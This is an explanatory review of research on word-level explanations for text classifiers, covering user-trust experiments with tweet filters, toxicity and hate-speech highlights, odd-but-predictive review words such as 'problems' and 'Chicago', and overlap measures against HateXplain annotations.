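The check also reveals little about the medium classifier, for which the faithful highlights scored 100%. That classifier counts votes from words, and the researchers had picked only words whose votes went to the winning class, so no other score was possible.

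A more basic limitation is that the researchers varied how faithful the highlights were but never asked anyone how plausible they looked. Random words can include an insult that any reader would accept as a reason to call the tweet offensive. The researchers note that they did not test highlights that look sensible but are unfaithful.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues built on this design in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, with 30 participants and a program that predicts students' grades. They found no significant difference in trust between faithful and unfaithful explanations, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The inputs may also matter, because inputs such as study time and absences look like sensible reasons for a grade whether or not the program relied on them, while random words in a tweet more often look wrong.

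### What people did with the filter's advice

The changed answers seem to contradict the questionnaire. People reported the most trust in the accurate classifier without highlights, but those who saw faithful highlights were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the rates and totals in Papenmeier's thesis. The published paper gives slightly different rates.

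| Classifier | Highlights | Switched from a wrong answer to the filter's right one | Switched from a right answer to the filter's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Faithful | 32 of 105 (30%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| | Random | 22 of 104 (21%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| | None | 31 of 98 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Medium | Faithful | 22 of 70 (31%) | 10 of 86 (12%) |
| | Random | 17 of 80 (21%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
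| | None | 20 of 67 (30%) | 7 of 76 (9%) |
| Bad | Faithful | 1 of 6 (17%) | 27 of 445 (6%) |
| | Random | 1 of 4 (25%) | 23 of 334 (7%) |
| | None | 2 of 6 (33%) | 31 of 337 (9%) |

To explain the contradiction, Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone go ahead at a photocopier if that person gave a reason, even an empty one. The effect disappeared when the request was more of a burden, which suggests that people comply automatically when they aren't paying much attention. Participants may have clicked through the tweets without much attention and only thought about the filter when they reached the questionnaire.

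This is possible, but the evidence for the contradiction comes from only seven people. The accurate classifier made at most one mistake per set, and in many sets none, so most participants had no chance to follow it into a mistake. Four people who saw faithful highlights did follow it into one, as did two who saw random highlights and one who saw no highlights. The paper reports a significant difference between the faithful-highlight and no-highlight groups, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The thesis also includes a warning that the numbers are small.

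The two measures may disagree even with more data, because someone can distrust a system's developers and still accept its classification of a particular tweet. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people's subjective ratings did not predict how well they performed on decision tasks.

The switches from wrong to right are more informative because there were many more chances to make them. For the accurate and medium classifiers combined, people accepted a good correction 21% of the time with random highlights (39 of 184) and 31% of the time otherwise (105 of 340). In the medium group, random highlights may also have led some people to abandon correct answers. People who had classified a tweet correctly, then saw the filter agree, switched to the wrong answer 12 times in 263 with random highlights and 4 times in 591 with faithful highlights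 or none.

I would treat these patterns as hints, because the researchers did not plan these comparisons and a few careless participants could account for the 12 switches. Nobody classified the tweets a second time without the filter, so we don't know how often people change their minds on their own. If the patterns are real, the random highlights mainly made people ignore good advice. With the medium classifier, people followed bad advice about as often regardless of the highlights.

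### Do highlights help people catch a classifier's mistakes?

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this with a much harder task. They first asked 108 crowdworkers to rate 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 54 people rating each one. Another 480 people then guessed what share of the raters had called each comment toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

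The researchers deliberately included many comments that their classifier got wrong. On this selection, the classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 86% on ordinary comments, while people working alone were right 54% of the time. Highlights could therefore improve people's results only by helping them see when to disagree with the classifier, not merely by persuading them to agree with it.

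| What people saw with the comment | Correct | Agreed with the classifier | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

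Showing the prediction raised people's agreement with the classifier by about ten percentage points, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Adding highlights did not significantly change agreement or accuracy, but it eliminated the extra 1.7 seconds that people spent on each comment when they saw only a prediction. Highlights without a prediction made people miss more toxicity, perhaps because people paid less attention to the rest of the comment.

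The last row comes close to the case that Papenmeier and colleagues left open. Its keywords came from a separate, simpler classifier that marks words such as "morons" in any context, so they looked sensible but did not necessarily match the prediction beside them. People agreed with the classifier that made the predictions as often as when they saw its own highlights.

This classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it considered harmless. Carton and colleagues found that highlights tended to make people agree less with the classifier's "toxic" predictions and more with its "nontoxic" ones. Readers can object to an odd highlighted word, but comments labeled nontoxic have few or no highlights. Checking explanations for unrelated words therefore does little to help readers catch insults that the filter misses.

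### Written explanations

Unlike highlights, sentences can explain how a word relates to a verdict. *BiasX* (2023), a study with more than 450 participants, found that written explanations helped people detect subtle toxicity, although poor ones could mislead them. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations made social media moderators faster.

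But fluent text can make a weak reason sound convincing. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, showed people 100 hate-speech decisions in four versions. One version gave only a BERT classifier's verdict. The other three had explanations written by a GPT model, which was given SHAP scores in one of them. Participants rated the written explanations higher than the bare verdict for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. Their trust hardly changed when the classification was wrong, with average ratings at 96% to 98% of those for correct classifications.

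Aziz also reports that participants couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, based on a correlation below 0.03 between their ratings and the thesis's measure of faithfulness. However, that measure relies on human rationales, so the result shows only that the ratings did not track agreement with annotators. It doesn't show whether people can recognise an accurate description of the classifier. The thesis also had only eight participants. Their 9,600 ratings describe those eight people in detail but are little help in estimating how much other readers would differ.

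### When rejecting an explanation helps

Ignoring a classifier's advice when its explanation looks odd helps people only if odd explanations are more common when the advice is wrong. Random highlights are the least favourable case, because they are equally common whether the advice is right or wrong. If the classifier is right 76% of the time, someone who ignored every prediction with odd highlights would reject about three right answers for each wrong one. Real explanations may be more useful, since people who rated explanations for classified software issue reports gave lower ratings when the classifier was wrong.

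The opposite problem is that a reasonable-looking explanation can make people rely more on a wrong prediction. In the job applicant experiment, Hunsicker and colleagues found that explanations made little difference when the system's scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, people who saw explanations stayed closer to those scores than people who didn't. They had no obvious reason to reject the explanations.

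Trustworthiness labels apply only to correct predictions, so a moderator who overrules the filter because of an "untrustworthy" label will replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The label is more useful to a developer, who can check whether the same odd words will cause mistakes on other texts.

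## Product reviews: words that look wrong but predict correctly

A developer who tests an odd word on other texts will sometimes find that it is a good clue. In Amazon reviews, "problems" predicts a positive review and "fit" predicts a negative one. Customers write "no more problems" when a product works. They expect a car part to fit, so they seldom mention it in a good review, and the word turns up mostly in complaints that a part didn't fit. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, selected 40 such words in each of five product categories and tested what people need to see before they accept them as clues.

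### Choosing words that are odd but useful

The researchers wanted words that predict well and still look wrong. They were not interested in words that matter only because a classifier has overfitted, i.e., learned accidents of its training data. For each category they trained a logistic regression on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. Each classifier had an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews. They then narrowed down the words in four steps:

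1. Take the 200 words with the highest weights, which are the best evidence for a positive review, and the 200 with the lowest, which are the best evidence for a negative one.
2. Use BART, a fairly small language model, to estimate how likely each word is to sound positive in a review of that kind of product.
3. Keep the positive words with an estimate below 0.2, the negative words with an estimate above 0.8, and words from both lists with estimates in between.
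4. Of these, keep only words whose removal causes a statistically significant drop in the classifier's performance.

The last step excludes words that the classifier could easily do without, although a significant drop may still be small. All the reviews come from Amazon, so this step can't show that a word would work elsewhere. The email header words in the newsgroup posts were a real fault, yet they would probably have passed the same test.

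Short phrases from the reviews make some of the selected words easier to understand:

| Word | Predicts | Phrases in positive reviews | Phrases in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| problems | positive | no more problems, without any problems | problems with, problems since |
| minutes | positive | 5 minutes to install | broke within minutes |
| star | negative | 5 star, star product | one star, half star |
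| money | negative | worth the money | waste of money |

The classifier probably could not rely on "no" instead of "problems", because the researchers removed very common words before training, and standard lists of these words include "no" and "not". It also ignores word order. It can learn only whether reviews that contain "problems" tend to be positive, given the other words in them.

The classifier also gives "problems" the same weight in every review, so the word counts as evidence for "positive" even when a customer has had "problems since" the first week. A reader who objects that the word isn't positive in that review is right, although it is a good clue on average.

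### Judging the words without help

The 300 participants had shopped and written reviews online. Qu and colleagues divided them into six groups of 50. One group received no help, and the other five each received a different kind. Each person judged four words, two with positive weights and two with negative ones. For each word, they moved a slider to show how positive or negative it was, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The slider had no midpoint, so everyone had to choose positive or negative. The correct answer to the last question was always "yes", but the participants didn't know that.

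Without help, people did only as well as someone tossing a coin for each question. They got the direction right 50% of the time, and they got it right and also endorsed the word as strong evidence 25% of the time.

The 50% figure depends partly on how the researchers chose the words. People who followed their first impression would be wrong about "problems" but right about some of the milder words with estimates in the middle. The 25% figure is harder to interpret because "strong evidence" is vague. Someone who realises that "problems" appears in both kinds of review could choose the right direction and still reasonably answer "no".

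The participants also never saw an explanation of a particular prediction. Those without help saw no reviews at all, so they were like someone reading LIME's list of scores, where "problems" appears alone. Someone who sees the word highlighted in the text can read the "no more" in front of it.

### Counts, examples and phrases

The other five groups saw information from the training reviews. One group saw label counts, a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. Another saw examples, which were 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. A third saw phrase patterns, which were up to five common phrases for each sentiment, with three reviews for each phrase. The remaining two groups saw label counts together with either examples or phrase patterns.

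A program found the phrases by starting with the word as it appeared in a review and adding neighbouring words, up to five on each side. It stopped at the shortest phrase for which BART's predicted probability of the review's sentiment was above 80%. From these, it selected common phrases that differed from each other in meaning.

This table shows where each group did significantly better than the group without help:

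| What people saw | Right direction | Right direction and endorsed | Valid uses described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | yes | yes | no |
| Examples | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Counts and examples | yes | yes | no |
| Counts and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart more or less gave people the answer, because the classifier had learned its weights from the same reviews. Anyone who saw that most reviews with "fit" were negative only had to move the slider toward negative. The chart was also the only kind of help that did not significantly slow people down in choosing a direction.

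But counts alone did not significantly improve people's ratings of the system, including how understandable, helpful and trustworthy they found it. Participants gave these ratings after seeing their four judgements next to the classifier's. People shown counts must have seen more matches than people without help, but they didn't report significantly more agreement with the classifier, so they seem to have copied the chart without being persuaded by it.

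This is probably because the chart showed them that "fit" goes with complaints but not why. They were no better than the group without help at describing how a reviewer might use such a word. Their caution was sensible, since a spurious correlation would produce an equally lopsided chart. Qu and colleagues warn that counts alone may lead people to accept that a classifier is right without understanding it.

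Examples showed how reviewers used the word, but always in 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, so people could not tell which use was more common. Reading the examples also made the people who saw them significantly slower overall.

Combining counts with examples or phrases worked best. Both combinations improved ratings of agreement, understanding, helpfulness, trust and usability. No kind of help made people more confident in their answers, and average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale.

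Better ratings don't prove that people understood the classifier. The researchers counted a described use as valid if it fitted the direction the participant had chosen, even if that direction was wrong, and people who saw phrases could copy them. The phrases also explain the training data rather than how the classifier calculates its predictions. "No more problems" explains well why "problems" and satisfaction go together on Amazon, but this classifier's input is only single words.

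Some participants came up with their own reasons. One suggested that "heavy" means sturdy. Another pointed out that the singular "star" is less likely to be positive than the plural in "five stars", and a third thought that people aren't usually happy if something "just works". Such reasoning about what a reviewer implies was rare, making up 56 of the 3,447 uses participants described. Most of the others were plain examples.

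### The cost of rejecting a good clue

A reader who rejects "problems" as a reason to call a review positive may not know how customers use the word, even if the reader understands its meaning, the classifier works well, and the explanation is accurate. Usage can also differ between product categories. "Minutes" predicts a positive review of a car product, because customers praise quick installation, but a negative review of a pet product, because customers complain that the product broke within minutes. A reader who has learned to accept the word in one category could still wrongly reject it in the other.

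*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), based partly on think-aloud sessions, identifies three kinds of intuition that lead people to override an AI prediction. One is intuition about features, which people use to find evidence in the explanation that discredits the prediction. If the explanation lists "problems" as a reason for a positive prediction, they may well treat the word as evidence against the prediction even though it isn't.

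Developers who act on these impressions could also damage the classifier. Crowdworkers improved the newsgroup classifier by deleting odd words, but the same procedure would harm the Amazon classifiers because the researchers selected only words whose removal lowers performance. About three quarters of the answers from people without help amounted to advice to drop a useful word or count it in the wrong direction.

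### A language model as a stand-in for intuition

The researchers used BART to find the odd words because asking people to do it would have taken a lot of work. BART is a model that can judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given a product category and a word, it estimated whether "positive" or "negative" described the word better. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training examples for the task.

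To check the estimates, the researchers had each participant judge ten other words before the main task. Participants relied only on intuition and answered "positive", "negative" or "not sure". Five people judged each of 600 words, and the researchers combined their answers into a score:

human score = (number of "positive" answers + 0.5 × number of "not sure" answers) ÷ 5

Three "positive" answers, one "not sure" and one "negative" give a score of 0.7. Across the 600 words, the human scores and BART's estimates had a correlation of 0.91.

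This is good evidence that a language model can predict how an average person will see a single word in a product review, which is all the experiment required. A developer could use the same estimates to find words that need further explanation.

The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement on borderline words. The researchers deliberately chose words from across the whole range of estimates, and including obviously positive or negative words makes a high correlation easier to get. Agreement on the words in between could be much lower. The scores are also averages over five people, so they don't show whether BART can predict what a particular reader will think. Most people agree on which words sound positive, but they may agree less on which words make a comment toxic or a review deceptive. Qu and colleagues mention both tasks as more complex cases that may need other tools.

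A more serious limitation is that BART estimates how a word looks to people, not whether it is a good clue. It rates "problems" as negative for much the same reason people do. An automated trust check that accurately reproduces human intuition will therefore also reproduce its mistakes and raise false alarms about valid words.

### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake review

People's intuitions are even less reliable when they can't do the task themselves. One widely used dataset contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by crowdworkers who imagined a stay. Classifiers trained on it treat the word "Chicago" as a strong sign that a review is fake. According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people who imagine a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it.

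Lai and colleagues distinguish between using a classifier to emulate human judgement and using it to discover patterns people don't know. Detecting fake reviews is a discovery task. Even after a tutorial, unassisted people were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for a simple classifier and 91% for BERT. People who misjudge the reviews this often can't reliably judge which words are good reasons for calling a review fake or genuine.

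Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, used language models to propose reasons why such words are predictive, then tested the proposals. They trained a logistic regression on the Chicago reviews ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth, and kept 30 words that were strong predictors every time. From these words, the language models derived nine general patterns. One proposed pattern, based on "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium", was that fake reviews often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Another, based on words such as "small", "bathroom" and "floor", was that genuine reviews describe specific features of the room.

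A plausible reason can still be invented, so the researchers tested whether the patterns helped four language models to recognise the fakes:

| Model | Accuracy without the patterns | Accuracy with the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 66.0% |

The gains are consistent but small. All four models became more willing to call a review fake, but a comparison on Haiku 4.5 suggests that not just any list of warning signs would have produced the gains. Only the patterns derived from the predictive words improved its accuracy. A list from the model's general knowledge reduced it to 59.9%, and a list based on 60 sample reviews reduced it to 62.7%. However, the predictive words came from the same 1,600 reviews that the researchers used for the test.

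They therefore also trained logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Accuracy was 74.0% with single words, 71.7% with scores for the nine patterns, and 77.9% with both. The pattern scores alone detected 86% of the fake reviews, compared with 60% for single words, but also produced more false alarms. Each pattern score was the probability that a language model prompted with the pattern would produce the review. That probability also depends on how long and how conventional the review is, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the proposed reasons.

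The best evidence about "Chicago" comes from Qu and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the reviews from the other three cities and found that the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of a fake. The word "Chicago" is of little use in judging a review of a Houston hotel, but fake reviews of hotels in other cities also tend to name the city.

This confirms the pattern but not the reason for it. Lai and colleagues think people who never stayed at the hotel lack specific places to mention. Qu and colleagues suggest that fake reviews promote the brand by giving the hotel's full name, which often includes the city. Either reason would make city names a sign of fakes everywhere, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

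The proposed patterns seem to help people. In a related experiment with 220 participants, those who had seen the patterns were better at detecting fake reviews on their own than those who had seen only the words. The researchers also interviewed eight people who had tried both kinds of explanation. The words alone confused all eight, who either ignored them or made up reasons for them. When they also saw the patterns, seven accepted those that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. They still judged by prior belief, but they could agree or disagree with a general claim instead of a word without context.

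It is less certain that the classifier detects deception at all. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, argue that successes in this field largely reflect how researchers collected the data. In the hotel datasets, real travellers wrote the genuine reviews, and researchers paid crowdworkers to write the fake ones. "Chicago" may therefore separate crowdworkers from travellers rather than lies from honest accounts. The reviews from the other cities have the same weakness, so they can't settle the question.

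Velutharambath and colleagues collected new texts in which everyone argued for a given statement, and they counted a text as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. The usual verbal signs of deception barely correlated with the labels, and classifiers did little better than chance. These texts were arguments rather than hotel reviews, so the result doesn't show that "Chicago" is a bad clue. But a reader who rejects that clue could be right about fake reviews on a real booking site, even if it works in the hotel-review dataset.

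### Classes marked by a missing word

A reader can accept "problems" or "Chicago" once someone explains why the word is predictive. In other cases, the classifier makes a prediction because a word is missing, so highlighting words in the text can't show the reason.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built such a case from 10,000 sentences of ten words each. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John", and in the other class a random word replaced it. The class depended only on whether "John" was present, so the task can be learned perfectly. They trained many copies of the language model RoBERTa on the sentences, changing only the random settings, and selected 100 that performed equally well. They then calculated importance scores by tracing each copy's output back through the network to the words.

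When "John" was present, the name got a high score and the other words got almost none. When it was absent, the scores were flatter, and the highest tended to be for words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the random word. A reader would rightly find such an explanation implausible, but that wouldn't mean the classifier was faulty, since it had learned the correct rule. LIME would have the same difficulty because it can only delete words that are in the text.

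Loncour and colleagues also measured how much the explanations varied between copies by correlating each copy's explanation with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1 for sentences with "John" and about 0.7 for sentences without it. Random scores would give about zero, so the copies largely ranked the same irrelevant words highly. A developer who retrained the classifier to check whether an odd word ranked highly by accident could easily see it at the top again.

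Real classes are rarely this simple, but many are defined by lacking certain features, such as comments that aren't toxic or email that isn't spam. This may partly explain why highlights looked arbitrary on inoffensive tweets. Loncour and colleagues found that explanations were also less stable for one class than the other when a classifier separated news reports from opinion pieces. This fits their result for the artificial sentences, but it doesn't show that missing words were the cause.

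One possible remedy comes from research on images. A classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout, which no score on a picture of a setter can reveal. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) instead calculate scores for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the wrong snout should get a negative score. The same method could be applied to the artificial sentences by scoring the words of a sentence containing "John" for the class of sentences without the name. "John" should get a strongly negative score, which would make the rule obvious.

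Hesse and colleagues caution that importance scores can be noisy, so a negative score doesn't prove that the classifier relies on something being absent. Their method also requires looking at a different example from the one being judged, but the annotators who labelled individual predictions as trustworthy or untrustworthy saw only the explanation of the prediction they were labelling.

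## Hate speech: comparing attributions with the words annotators marked

Asking people to judge explanations is slow, and researchers have to repeat this for every new classifier or attribution method. Instead, they often have annotators label a set of texts once and mark the words that justify each label. A program can then compare any explanation with the marked words and report the overlap as the explanation's plausibility. Most of the trustworthiness labels described earlier come from this kind of overlap.

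Hate-speech comparisons usually take the annotators' marks from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. According to *X-MuTeST* (2026), which provides new marks for Hindi, Telugu and English, *HateXplain* is still one of the few English hate-speech datasets with marked words.

### How the annotators marked the posts

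Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words from existing hate-speech lists. They selected 253 crowdworkers who had done well in a trial. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. The researchers excluded from their analysis the 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed.

When a majority of annotators labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words or phrases that could justify that label. The researchers tried to assign this task to people who had labelled the post, but couldn't always do so. Some workers may therefore have marked words to justify a label they would not have chosen. Workers marked between five and six words per post on average, and posts averaged 23 words.

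Nobody marked anything in the 7,814 normal posts, so the marks can't help anyone judge a filter's reasons for calling a post harmless.

To merge the marks, the researchers gave each word a 1 or a 0 for each worker and took the average, so a word marked by two workers out of three gets 0.67. They then converted the averages into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = exp(average mark / τ) ÷ sum of exp(average mark / τ) over all words in the post

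The setting τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the marked words. If every annotator marked the same five words in a 20-word post, those words would get 48% of the total weight at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.2. Mathew and colleagues chose τ using validation data.

The marks are also unreliable when the labels they justify are wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a new classifier disagreed with the dataset's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed these posts and found 335 of the labels problematic. For example, some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. The specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other labels are wrong.

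### Three ways to score the overlap

HateXplain and many later studies use three measures:

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that are both highlighted and marked, divided by the number that are highlighted, marked or both.
- Token F1 combines precision (the share of highlighted words that annotators marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the explanation highlights). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
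- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking. A common way to calculate it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision each time a marked word appears, and average those values.

IoU and token F1 require choosing how many words to highlight. Mathew and colleagues take the top five because annotators marked about that many.

Take an invented post about an invented town: "On Tuesday those Norwick vermin should all be sent home." Annotators mark "Norwick", "vermin", "sent" and "home". Two explanations of the label "hateful" rank the ten words as follows, with marked words in bold:

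| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday (0.60) | **vermin** (0.40) |
| 2 | **vermin** (0.12) | **Norwick** (0.30) |
| 3 | **sent** (0.10) | should (0.06) |
| 4 | **home** (0.08) | all (0.05) |
| 5 | those (0.04) | **sent** (0.04) |
| 6 | should (0.03) | **home** (0.03) |
| 7–9 | three unmarked words | three unmarked words |
| 10 | **Norwick** (0.00) | one unmarked word |

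If the top four words count as highlighted, A has three marked words and B has two:

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| Token F1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/10) ÷ 4 = 0.58 | (1 + 1 + 3/5 + 4/6) ÷ 4 = 0.82 |

A does better than B on IoU and token F1, although it gives "Tuesday" five times the score of any other word. B, whose two highest-scoring words are both marked, does better on AUPRC. If only the top two words counted, B would do better on all three measures, with a token F1 of 0.67 against 0.33 for A.

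IoU and token F1 always agree on which of two explanations of the same text is better, because token F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). They can disagree over a whole dataset because researchers usually count an explanation as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5, then calculate an F1 score from the matches (IoU-F1). Suppose annotators mark five words in each of two posts, and two methods each highlight five words per post. A method that finds three of the marked words in both posts has an average token F1 of 0.6 but no matches. A method that finds four in one post and one in the other averages only 0.5 but has one match. Mathew and colleagues also apply IoU to phrases, which is stricter because a single highlighted word can't match a marked phrase of two or more words.

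In their results, token F1 and IoU-F1 sometimes ranked classifiers differently on the plausibility of their explanations. With LIME explanations, a classifier built on BERT scored higher than an older type of network on token F1 (0.47 to 0.39) but lower on IoU-F1 (0.12 to 0.17).

### Annotators disagree about the words

The measures use the merged marks as the correct answer, but annotators often mark different words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, measured this disagreement in HateXplain and in a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. In the table, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

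| | HateXplain (English) | HateBRXplain (Portuguese) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per post | three crowdworkers | two experts |
| Labels | hateful, offensive, normal | offensive, not offensive |
| Agreement on labels (alpha) | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on words (alpha) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Average IoU between annotators' marks | 0.35 | 0.67 |

If two people each mark five words, an IoU of 0.35 means they share two or three, and 0.67 means they share four. A typical pair of HateXplain annotators would therefore fail the benchmark's own test for a match, which requires an IoU above 0.5. The Portuguese annotators may have agreed more because they were experts, because they had only two labels to choose from, or because the comments were easier, but the comparison can't separate these reasons.

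A majority vote can discard a relevant word, as it does for one HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration. Two annotators called the post hateful and marked words such as "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic". The third called it offensive and also marked "idiot". The majority version leaves out "idiot", so an explanation that ranks this obvious insult first loses points. Graded marks would give "idiot" a value of one third.

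Muscato and colleagues tested what happens when graded marks replace the majority vote. They trained BERT classifiers to use the marks in one of two ways. One method, SRA, pushes the classifier's attention weights towards the marked words while it learns the labels. The other, MRP, first trains the classifier to predict hidden marks and then trains it on the labels. The researchers used the attention weights as the explanations. For each method, this table compares the majority version with the graded version that had the highest token F1:

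| Dataset | Method | Marks | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | SRA | Majority | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | | Graded | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| | MRP | Majority | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| | | Graded | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | SRA | Majority | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| | | Graded | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| | MRP | Majority | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | | Graded | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

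Muscato and colleagues conclude that the measures generally favour "softer" marks, which for them include both graded marks and the set of all words that any annotator marked. The evidence for graded marks in particular is weaker, because they did better in only five of the twelve comparisons in this table, and in none for SRA on the Portuguese comments. The graded versions generally also replaced the majority label with the spread of the annotators' labels, so the marks may not explain all of the differences. The researchers also used a single fixed random seed, so some of the smaller gaps could be noise.

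The results confirm that the overlap measures are not interchangeable. Across about ten English versions, the correlation with AUPRC was 0.01 for IoU-F1 and 0.50 for token F1.

Graded marks are worth keeping because they preserve more information about what annotators thought. But they still record which words people chose as their own reasons, not how they would judge someone else's.

### Choosing reasons and judging them

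A reader can accept a reason they would not have chosen. Someone who marks only "vermin" in the Norwick post may well agree that "those" adds contempt when they see it highlighted. The overlap measures still count "those" as an error, just as they count "Tuesday" as one.

A short explanation can also be convincing without covering all the marked words. If an explanation of the Norwick post highlights only "vermin", few readers will object, and that word may be enough for the classifier to make the same prediction. But this explanation misses three of the four marked words, so its token F1 is 0.40, compared with 0.75 for Explanation A, which ranks "Tuesday" highest.

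A more serious problem for research on unrelated words is that none of the three measures reflects how far apart the scores are, and neither does the overlap rule behind many trustworthiness labels. If the score for "Tuesday" fell from 0.60 to 0.13, it would still rank first, and IoU, token F1 and AUPRC would stay the same. But a reader would see "Tuesday" barely leading the list instead of dominating it.

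An explanation can also get a high overlap score even though some readers would reject it. The three content words that annotators marked most often in offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts, and one of them is "white". An explanation that ranks "white" first will often score well, but a reader worried about bias may object to a filter that relies so heavily on a word for a group of people.

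Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, warn that overlap measures may not represent human intuition well. They still recommend adding marked words to benchmarks in the short term, because annotators already have to find reasons when they choose a label, and marking the relevant words takes little extra effort. In the longer term, they suggest using people's judgements of explanations to train a program that could score new explanations without marked words.

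### Does overlap predict people's ratings?

In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) compared overlap to direct judgements. They took 50 random sentences from film reviews and highlighted either the words people had marked or the words chosen by one of four methods, all trained partly on human marks. Every version of a sentence had the same number of highlighted words. Five people guessed the classifier's prediction. In a separate task, five people saw the prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it.

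| Highlights | Correct guesses | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | not rated |
| Human marks | 81% | 4.00 |
| DLM-FP (one of the researchers' own methods) | 84% | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 81% | 3.64 |
| AA-FP (another of their methods) | 72% | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41% | 2.97 |

A2R+P had high overlap with the human marks but the lowest rating. Its classifier often predicted the wrong class, but its highlights resembled the reasons people gave for the correct class. A reader might see "wonderful" highlighted as the reason for a negative prediction. Chan and colleagues call this method a great example of how automatic evaluation of plausibility can mislead.

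The failure arises because annotators justify the true label, while an explanation is supposed to justify the predicted one. The problem disappears if researchers look only at correct predictions, as they do for trustworthiness labels, because the two labels are then the same. Among the other three methods, SGT+P and AA-FP had both lower overlap and lower ratings than DLM-FP. So overlap may be a reasonable way to rank methods whose predictions are mostly correct, although three methods are very little evidence.

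The study provides weaker evidence on whether overlap can identify an individual bad explanation. The five raters agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and even the words marked by human annotators received an average rating of only 4 out of 5. The highlights also didn't show each word's score through shading or numbers, so the raters could not object to an unrelated word because of its high score.

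Muscato and colleagues showed five people from varied backgrounds the predicted labels and highlighted words for 40 HateXplain posts and asked them to score each explanation's plausibility from 1 to 5. Agreement was low overall. One post complained about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and the classifier's highlights included "joining", "better", "be" and "women". Two raters gave this explanation a 4, and the others gave it a 3, a 2 and a 1, so no single overlap score can represent all five opinions.

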